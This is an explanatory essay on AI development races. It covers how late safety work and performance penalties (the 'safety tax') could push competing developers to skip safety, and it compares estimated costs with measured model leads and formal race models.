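# Late safety work and performance penalties: how the timing and cost of AI safety affect racing

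## What are the two conditions?

Making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe may involve late safety work and performance penalties. Late safety work is safety work that developers can't do, or can't finish, until they have largely built the system. A performance penalty is the speed, capability or usefulness that a system loses because its developer builds or runs it safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that either could be dangerous in a close race, because a developer that does the late work or accepts the penalty may fall behind one that does not.

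Reasoning about incentives can address whether such costs would push developers to skip safety, but whether the costs are large is an engineering question that has to be answered by looking at real systems. Someone could accept the argument about incentives and still think the costs are too small to matter.

### From training to use

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. Work on a new language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer's computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Compute is expensive and scarce, and a developer's share of it strongly affects how capable its models can be.

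A freshly pretrained model is awkward to use because it has only learned to continue text. Post-training turns it into a product, and most safety training happens at this stage. Jan Leike, who worked on post-training at OpenAI, described the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT. Staff collect prompts and write demonstrations of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Finally, people evaluate the result. Each step depends on the output of the one before and usually needs some debugging. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the whole sequence took about nine months. By the time of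 the essay, OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code.

Those months should not all be counted as time added by safety work, because the same training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to answer ordinary ones. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the post-trained models to raw ones of similar size. A developer with no interest in safety would still do a good deal of post-training.

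After release, the model runs on the developer's servers, often behind safeguards, which are filters, monitors and access limits placed around the finished model. Meanwhile, rivals are building their own models. The lead is how far the front-running developer is ahead of its nearest rival, usually measured in time. If the rival would need eight months to reach the front-runner's current position, the lead is eight months.

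### Bostrom's argument

In his work on openness, Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers published more of their source code, algorithms and scientific insights. He thought it probably would be in the near term, but he worried about the later period around the arrival of AI systems that match or greatly exceed human intelligence. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them are close to the front and the lead shrinks. He then asked what a front-runner with a small lead can no longer do without losing it.

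A developer in a tight race can no longer pause without risking its lead. It may need to pause to solve what Bostrom called the control problem, which is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. A solution might depend on the details of the particular system, and some necessary part of the control mechanism might be impossible to invent or install until the rest of the system is highly developed. The developer would then have to be able to stop making the system smarter while the control work catches up. Slowing or pausing capability work for this reason is also known as pacing. Bostrom's example is a control solution that takes six more months to design, implement and test after the rest of the AI is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that spends those six months may lose the lead to a less careful one, and perhaps also its influence over what happens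 next.

The second condition is that making the AI safe also makes it perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He also considers the case where safety requires limiting what the system can do. If only one developer accepts such a handicap, it could lose the lead even if it finishes building its AI at the same time as its rivals.

Late safety work delays a system that is otherwise ready, but the system can run at full strength once the work is done. A performance penalty lasts as long as the developer keeps the measure that causes it. Bostrom points out that this may be only until someone finds a control method without the disadvantage. He thought the situation could be saved even if the trade-off between safety and efficiency is permanent. A front-runner with enough of a lead could get by with a less efficient AI for a while,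 and use the time to bring about global coordination that stops anyone from launching the more efficient and less desirable kind. In all of these cases the developer uses its lead to make safety possible, and a penalty that ends after a year uses up the lead in roughly the same way as a delay.

Written out as a conditional, the argument has three premises.

1. Making the AI safe carries a cost of one of these two kinds: a necessary part of the safety work can only come late, or the safe system performs worse.
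2. Competition is tight, so the front-runner's lead is too small to absorb that cost.
3. At least one rival near the front will go ahead without paying it.

If all three hold, a developer that does safety work loses its lead to one that doesn't, so developers that want to stay ahead are under pressure to skip that work.

Bostrom supports the third premise by arguing that a larger pool of developers with nearly state-of-the-art systems is more likely to contain at least one that will proceed without adequate safeguards, and that its members will find it harder to all agree not to. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how strong the effect can be. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance of being reckless enough to proceed. The chance that at least one does so is 19% with two rivals and about 65% with ten.

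The second premise depends on how large the front-runner's lead is relative to the setback from safety work, so a six-month delay may erase one front-runner's lead but not another's. Bostrom's example of a front-runner with slack is a large coalition with a sizeable advantage in technology or computing power.

A developer could accept all the premises and still prefer losing the lead to skipping safety, since the winner also has to live with an unsafe AI. The pressure to skip safety depends partly on what race models call enmity, which is how much worse a developer considers a rival's safe win than its own.

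The paper's claims about openness bear only on the second and third premises: publishing tightens the race and adds rivals. The first premise is a supposition ("if it turns out", "suppose, for example"). Bostrom measures neither the delay nor the performance penalty, and his figures of six months and a hundredfold slowdown are illustrations. He called his analysis "tentative and preliminary", and added in a note that many considerations he covered in a few words could each fill a paper. So it would be wrong to cite him as having found that safety work takes a long time or reduces performance. The argument also doesn't depend on openness, because anything else that brings rivals close together, such as staff changing employers or several companies buying the same chips, would support the second premise equally well.

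### Where the word "tax" comes from

Bostrom had used a version of the second condition before. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he sketched a race in which each team's performance depends on its capability, which combines raw ability and luck, and on a penalty term for the cost of its safety precautions. Neither the book nor the 2017 paper calls this penalty a "tax", and the paper's term is "handicap".

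In the same year, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that alignment causes delay because developers have to write extra code, do extra testing and can't always do things the fastest way. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability. Aligning it means getting it to pursue what its makers intend.

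The phrase "alignment tax" spread through the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He used it in a talk whose overview slide he posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment under the post, Rohin Shah, another researcher, defined it as "extra technical cost for safety". *Alignment Tax*, a later reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives "safety tax" as an alternative name and warns that "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developer time, extra compute or lost performance as well as money. According to the entry, the tax could range from zero, where a developer loses nothing by aligning its system, to a maximum, where an aligned system is useless and the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The entry says the truth is probably somewhere in between. It also credits Christiano with dividing the possible responses in two: developers and governments can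 become more willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

"Safety tax" is the better name for the total, since some of it has little to do with alignment. For example, a filter that stops customers from misusing a perfectly obedient model adds to the total. Here, the safety tax means all the extra time, money and lost performance of a safe system compared with an equally advanced unsafe one. The comparison is a little awkward because developers seldom build the unsafe version, so someone has to estimate how it would have performed.

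### Money and staff

That definition also covers a third disadvantage, which Bostrom's two conditions leave out. Safety work uses researchers, compute and money that the developer could have used for capability. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) separated the three by comparing a system with its competitors on performance, the cost of building and operating it, and how soon it can exist. To show why this matters, he imagined a race in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner wins outright. A project whose AI is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses that race. In a slow economic competition over decades, the same 100 days would hardly matter, and price and performance would decide the winner. He offered these scenarios as sketches and did not say he thought they were the most likely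 futures.

Leike's essay divides the tax in much the same way. A performance tax is performance lost relative to an unaligned baseline. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, compute, and pay for human raters. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, he put total development costs at perhaps 5–20% of GPT-3's, and called this a pretty rough guess.

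A developer with ample resources can pay that kind of cost without losing time or performance. It can hire a second team and buy more chips while the people working on capability carry on as before. Money helps much less with late safety work, because developers can't test a system until it exists, and steps that depend on each other have to happen in order however many people are available. Bostrom mentions in a note that safety work may also be harder to split among many researchers than capability work.

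The distinction gets weaker when resources are short. If a developer already uses every chip it can get, an hour of compute spent on safety testing is an hour taken from training, which delays the AI or makes it weaker. Some formal work assumes this trade-off from the start. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which each developer splits its spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety determines the chance of disaster, and spending on performance determines how well the developer competes. Every dollar spent on one is taken from the other, so no developer in the model is rich enough to avoid the choice.

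Conversion also works in the other direction. Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra compute needed to make up the loss. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%. A rich developer might accept that, but it would find Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown harder to offset by buying more compute, because running a hundred copies of a slow system does not make any of them faster.

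In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt defines the safety tax as total investment in safety divided by total investment in capability, so ten dollars on safety for every hundred on capability is a 10% tax. The ratio is useful for tracking a technology as it develops, and he guesses that the highest ratio ever required matters most to whether the world manages to invest enough in safety. He concedes that the ratio ignores sequence, and that some kinds of safety work may only meaningfully start at a certain level of capability. A developer that spends 1% of its budget on six months of final testing has a very low tax by this measure, but the delay could still lose it a close race.

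### Dafoe's version of the question

The AI safety section of Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), published a year after Bostrom's paper, poses the engineering question more fully than Bostrom had. Dafoe asks for the "safety production function", which maps inputs to the amount of safety they produce. His inputs include money, talent and compute, time for evaluation, and limits on the speed, generality or capability of the system in use, so they cover all three costs. He also asks how far developers need to spend time or resources early or late in development. Dafoe argues that if safety reduces performance only slightly, and small differences in performance bring little profit or power, ordinary institutions can probably manage the problem. If safety reduces performance sharply, or a slight edge over rivals is worth a great deal, governing AI becomes much harder and may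 call for extreme measures.

Dafoe sorted the views he saw around him by how much safety would add to the cost of a system, but he did not choose one. The added cost is 1–10% for those who think the problem is easy, 10–100% for a middle group, and 100% or far more for those who think it is hard or nearly impossible. His list also includes "We don't know." The most pessimistic version of the middle view is Bostrom's first condition with a longer delay. On that view, safety would not be hard for people who had two years to work on it once the system existed, but would be almost impossible for people who did not.

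## When does a delay or a loss of performance cost a developer its lead?

A developer loses its lead if it is delayed for longer than that lead while its rival keeps working. Bostrom's six months of control work would leave a front-runner with an eight-month lead two months ahead, but would put one with a four-month lead two months behind. If the rival also delays, the lead shrinks only by the difference between the two delays, so a rival that spends four months on late safety work would gain two months on the front-runner instead of six.

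The front-runner has to guess how far ahead it is. If it thinks four months and twelve months are equally likely, a six-month delay would have a 50% chance of losing it the lead, even though its average estimated lead is eight months.

### Shortening a delay, and repeating it

A developer can shorten the delay by starting safety work early. Researchers might write the tests, build the monitoring tools and rehearse on weaker models while engineers are still building the system. If the whole job takes D months and the developer can do a fraction *a* of it in advance, the delay is (1 − *a*) × D. For example, doing half of a six-month job early leaves three months of late safety work, so a developer with a four-month lead stays in front. That developer has to do more than a third of the job early to keep its lead. Some of the early work may be wasted if the real system behaves differently from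 the models that researchers rehearsed on.

A delay also matters more if it accumulates from one model to the next. Suppose two developers each need six months to build a model, and the more careful one adds a month of safety work at the end. If its engineers start on the next model during that month, every release is a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If they have to wait, the careful developer takes seven months per model and loses another month to its rival each time, so a four-month lead is gone after four models, or 28 months.

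Engineers have to wait when they need the tested model to help build the next one, when the safety team is using the chips they need, or during the one-time pause that Bostrom describes. If that pause produces a control method that also works for later models, the developer needs a large enough lead only at that point. If each new model needs its own control method, the delays will eventually use up any fixed lead, unless rivals lose as much time on each of their models.

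### How many rivals are close enough to matter

A front-runner that uses up its lead loses its place to a less careful developer only if such a developer exists. Suppose each of *n* rivals would go ahead without adequate safety work with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.1, this probability is 27% for three rivals, just over half for seven, and 65% for ten. With ten rivals, it falls to 10% only if each rival is about 1% likely to go ahead.

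*n* should include only rivals that trail the leader by less than the length of the delay. A one-month delay might let two rivals catch up, and a six-month delay might let ten. A longer delay therefore uses up more of the lead and raises the odds that a reckless rival could take it.

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers read the same research, face many of the same laws and hear about the same accidents. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a public scare makes every rival hold back, and that otherwise each independently goes ahead with probability 20%. Each rival is still 10% likely to go ahead overall, but the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 45% instead of 65%. If all rivals always made the same choice, the chance would be 10%, however many there were.

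*p* can also rise with *n*, because a developer that would have held back against one rival may decide, against ten, that somebody will go ahead anyway. And as time passes, more developers can reach any given level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that better chips and better algorithms both reduce the hardware a developer needs to train a model to that level.

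### Converting a penalty into time

A performance penalty doesn't come in months, but AI gets cheaper every year, and that makes a conversion possible. Suppose a safe system costs *k* times as much to run as an unsafe system that does the same work equally well. Suppose also that efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, so that the same work costs 1/*g* as much a year later. The safe system becomes as cheap as the unsafe one is today after *t* years, where *g*ᵗ = *k*. Solving for *t* gives

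*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. By then the unsafe system has become cheaper as well, so the safe system stays *t* years behind for as long as the penalty lasts.

At *g* = 3, Bostrom's hundredfold penalty is equivalent to a delay of about 4.2 years. A system that costs twice as much to run is 7.6 months behind, one that costs 25% more is about 2.4 months behind, and one that costs 1% more is about three days behind. Delay grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio, so very large penalties look milder in time than in money. The hundredfold penalty adds about 400 times as much cost as the 25% one, but only about 21 times as much delay.

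The formula only covers losses that more computing power can make up, so it leaves out slow answers and tasks that the safe system can't do at all. It also assumes that the penalty stays the same from one model to the next, and that safe systems gain as much from each improvement as unsafe ones. If a new technique for making models faster were hard to combine with a particular way of monitoring them, for example, the safe system would fall further behind than the formula predicts.

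### How fast is efficiency improving?

*The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the cost of running models, provides the estimate closest to the one the formula requires. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. Competition and better hardware caused part of that fall. After restricting the data to open models and dividing out the decline in hardware prices, the paper found that algorithms improved about threefold a year.

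Most other estimates are about the computing power needed to train a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between how much less compute later models need to reach a fixed capability and how much more capability developers get from a fixed amount of compute. The formula uses the first measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, including one from *The Price of Progress* and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, so *g* is between 2.8 and 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a wider range of two- to sixfold a year, and the forecaster Eli Lifland's best guess is about 6.3.

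Some comparisons call for a faster *g*. If customers choose the cheaper product, cheaper chips help the safe system as much as better algorithms do, so the full tenfold fall in price may be the right figure. For a penalty on training, the figure could be 13.5, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets by multiplying a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by the growth in compute spent on developers' largest training runs, about 4.5-fold a year. The highest estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concerns how quickly developers find cheaper ways to train models to a level that someone has already reached, so it applies better to followers than to front-runners. At the low end, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that efficiency in small training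 runs of a fixed size doubles only about every 13 months, which is a 1.9-fold gain a year.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Basis | 100 times costlier | 25% costlier | 1% costlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Forethought, small training runs | 7.2 years | 4.2 months | 6 days |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | 4.2 years | 2.4 months | 3 days |
| 10 | *The Price of Progress*, fastest fall in price | 2 years | 5 weeks | 1.6 days |
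| 13.5 | Threefold efficiency with 4.5-fold compute growth | 1.8 years | 1 month | 1.4 days |
| 60 | MIRI, catching up | 1.1 years | 20 days | 21 hours |

At all these rates, a 1% penalty sets a developer back by less than a week and a hundredfold penalty by more than a year. A 25% penalty (the middle column) could mean a delay of three weeks or four months, depending on the rate, and that difference could decide whether the developer keeps its lead.

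The research group Epoch AI warns that the underlying estimates are very uncertain, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. This matters for the formula because a company can keep its data to itself, and then rivals don't all improve at the same rate.

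Progress may also be much less smooth than a constant *g* implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, which current language models use. It attributes most of the rest to a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. If gains arrive in jumps like these, a developer with a 25% penalty might wait years for the next one and then make up the whole loss at once.

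Faster progress (a higher *g*) reduces the penalty in months shown in the table, but the safe system still costs *k* times as much as its unsafe competitor. A lead also shrinks in months, because rivals cover the same ground sooner, so the comparison between penalty and lead may hardly change. Late safety work is different if it depends on people running tests and studying the results. It then takes six months however fast the field is moving, so faster progress lets rivals get further in that time.

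### When the AI does the research

So far the penalty has been a fixed lag. The lag grows if the developer uses the system for its research, because a weaker system slows down work on its successor. Suppose AI does all of the research and the safe version works at 80% of the speed of the unsafe one. After a year, the developer has made as much progress as it would have made in 9.6 months with the unsafe version, so it has lost 2.4 months. It loses another 2.4 months the next year.

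A system that costs 25% more to run does 80% as much work for the same money, so this is the 25% penalty from the table in a different setting. At *g* = 3, the penalty makes the product 2.4 months late, and the slower research adds another 2.4 months for each year the penalty lasts, for a total of 7.2 months after two years. If only the slower research is counted, a developer that works at 80% speed stays ahead for five times the length of its lead. A four-month lead would last 20 months against a rival that works at full speed.

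The loss is smaller if AI does only part of the research. If it does a quarter of the work and people do the rest at their usual pace, the overall speed is 95%, and the developer loses about 18 days a year. The loss is also smaller if something else limits the pace of research. For example, if a system spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, thinking more slowly adds little delay.

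How much research AI can take over is still in dispute. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) was its first released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety rules, according to the safety document that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch studies AI but doesn't build frontier models, so the result is only indirect evidence about research inside the companies that do.

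### How large leads have been

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, which is shorter than a six-month delay.

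Those figures understate how long companies led, because a company's new model often overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, but OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row, slightly more than six months. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5.

Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro very slightly ahead, because Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer.

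The newest figures show the same rapid turnover. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That month, Fable 5.2 also took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra was second in that index and Gemini 4 Carbon was behind it on 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so three companies had models within five points of the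 top.

A single overall score also doesn't show which company leads in each skill. When GPT-6 Astra first topped Epoch's index, it led clearly in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 points to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If AI speeds up AI research, a lead in software engineering may matter more than a lead in the overall score.

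### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. The time by which open-weight models lag a front-runner is therefore roughly how long the front-runner has before people can use similar capabilities without safeguards.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For the best open-weight model available each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight models had fallen slightly further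 behind.

The lag between open and closed models seems to be longer in some fields. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models lag by four to seven months in cyber abilities, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

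Epoch thinks its four-month figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

### Setting the costs against the leads

Solving the formula for the penalty gives the largest one that a lead can offset. A developer that is *t* years ahead of its rival keeps some lead until its system costs *g*ᵗ times as much to run.

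| Measured lead or lag | Extra running cost it covers at *g* = 3 | At *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top since GPT-4, about 7 weeks | 16% | 36% |
| Open-weight lag, 4 months | 44% | 115% |
| Open-weight lag on the stricter test, 6 months | 73% | 216% |
| GPT-4's time at the top, 352 days | 188% | 821% |

On these figures, a typical leading model since GPT-4 could have a penalty of a few per cent without losing first place to the next leading model. A 25% penalty would be too much at *g* = 3 but not at *g* = 10. However, a delay and a penalty both use up the same lead. If a developer with a four-month lead spends three months on late safety work, it has one month left, which at *g* = 3 offsets only about 10% in extra running costs.

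Bostrom's hundredfold penalty is far larger than anything in the table. Even GPT-4's lead would have covered a penalty of only about threefold at *g* = 3, or ninefold at *g* = 10.

### Public leads and private leads

These measurements all use models the public can see, but Bostrom's argument is about what developers have built. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or secrecy. OpenAI also used GPT-6.2 Astra internally, so the model's public release date doesn't show when the company first had a working system.

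Safety work can make a developer's lead look smaller than it is, because it delays the release. Suppose one company finishes building a model in January and tests it until April, while a rival finishes a similar model in March and releases it at once. The first company has a private lead of two months, measured by when the models were finished, but a public lead of minus one month, measured by when they were released. The public lead already reflects the three months of testing, so subtracting those months from it would count them twice.

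The public lead overstates the front-runner's real lead when only the rival is holding a model back. A front-runner that looks four months ahead in public may have no private lead at all, and it can't check because it doesn't know what its rivals have yet to release. A developer deciding whether it can take three months for late safety work without losing its lead may therefore have to rely on a public lead that is wrong by as much as three months.

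## Why would a developer skip safety if an unsafe AI would harm it too?

A developer that cuts safety to keep its lead could be harmed by its own AI. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raised this problem in 2015 while running an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which treats safety precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. She objected that if precautions only reduced performance, nobody would take them, even without competition. In reality, the winner benefits greatly from its own precautions, because winning is worth nothing if the winner's AI destroys the world.

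Suppose a team can choose between a 60% chance of winning with an AI that is 50% likely to be safe and a 40% chance of winning with one that is 90% likely to be safe. If the team cares only about winning safely, it should choose the safer AI, which gives it a 36% chance of doing so instead of 30%. Bostrom wrote that a race might drive precautions down to the minimum, but Grace pointed out that many models would predict only that teams take fewer precautions than people would want.

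### How much safety can the leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety survives competition when the winner has a reason to be careful. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

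A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore prefers to overtake if

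*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The runner-up could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing. It values the leader's success half as much as its own, so a 60% chance that the leader succeeds is worth the same to it as a 30% chance that it succeeds itself. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

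So the leader may want more safety but be unable to get it. If it raised its safety level to 0.5 at enmity 1, the runner-up could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, and a disaster would be more likely than before.

Safety in this model is a performance penalty because it is subtracted directly from a team's score. The score could also represent time, with a lead of 0.3 standing for some number of months, and the same equations would then describe a delay. But the model has no sequence of events, so it can't distinguish safety work that a team does early from work that has to wait until the AI exists.

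### More teams and more information

Now suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting safety when µ is small.

If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/*n* of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

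*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams mean less safety because a team's own recklessness costs it something only when it wins. One of five equal teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it gives the danger less weight than one of two would.

In a third version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then choose more safety than weak ones, since they expect to win without cutting corners. The formulas for the three versions give these chances of disaster:

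| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, enmity 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, enmity 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 3, enmity 1, two teams | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| µ = 3, enmity 1, five teams | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Racing leaves all the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the model to study profit sharing, writes out each firm's expected payoff across all outcomes of the race. For the two teams in the top row under public information, that payoff is about 0.17 each. If both could commit to complete safety, each would get 0.5.

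Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception under private information. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Surprisingly, the model is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes when the top two teams see that they are close. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes when every team is weak. As µ grows, this becomes rare faster than a close race does, so public information is more dangerous at µ = 3. Private information is more dangerous when µ and enmity are both low. Rankings such as Epoch AI's index move real developers towards the public case, although the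 capabilities of unreleased models remain partly hidden.

### What if the best team doesn't always win?

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which matters less as a number *m*, called decisiveness, increases. At *m* = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues built.

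More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then improves a team's chance of winning by more. The finding that ignorance is safest still holds, but public information is worse than private information only in decisive races. In an example with enmity of 0.9 from a 2022 draft of the paper, it is worse only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because teams that discover they are far apart stop cutting corners, while teams with private information never learn that a rival has no real chance of winning.

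How decisive a lead is in the real race depends on what drives progress. A lead in compute should be fairly decisive if developers mostly advance by applying more compute to known methods, but a follower has a better chance of finding the right algorithm first if nobody knows which one will work. The draft makes this point but doesn't estimate *m* for the AI industry, so the model alone isn't enough to determine whether published rankings make real developers more reckless.

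Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When part of the danger comes from the loser's AI, both teams choose less safety. For example, suppose that neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and the loser contributes half of the risk. Each team then chooses half as much safety as it would if the winner contributed all of the risk, unless it would have been completely safe anyway. A team this hostile considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it ignores the harm its AI might do if it loses.

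### Safe developers that move more slowly

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. A reckless one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed *v*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. (The paper's symbols for these are *s* and *p*ᵣ.) Developers copy whichever behaviour has been earning more, so they don't have to calculate the best strategy.

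When the final prize is large and close, the outcome depends almost entirely on *v* and *p*. If two developers are both reckless, the prize comes *v* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. They would do better if both were safe whenever *v*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Recklessness can still spread above that threshold. A reckless developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it when it meets another reckless one, which adds up to one and a half prizes. A safe developer gets half a prize against another safe one and nothing against a reckless one. Allowing for speed and risk, recklessness pays better until 1.5*v*(1 − *p*) falls to 0.5, so safety spreads only if

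*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If reckless developers are 50% faster, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if all of them acted safely, but recklessness prevails. Above 78%, the danger is enough to keep developers acting safely.

The dilemma zone widens as safety slows developers less. It runs from 9% to 70% if reckless developers are 10% faster, and from 1% to 67% if they are 1% faster. The lower end falls quickly because developers gain little speed when all of them are reckless. The upper end falls much less because any difference in speed still decides who gets the whole prize, so developers have almost as much reason to skip safety when the penalty is small as when it is large. This depends on the assumption that the faster developer always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues questioned. With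 some luck in the race, a developer that is 1% slower would still win nearly half the time.

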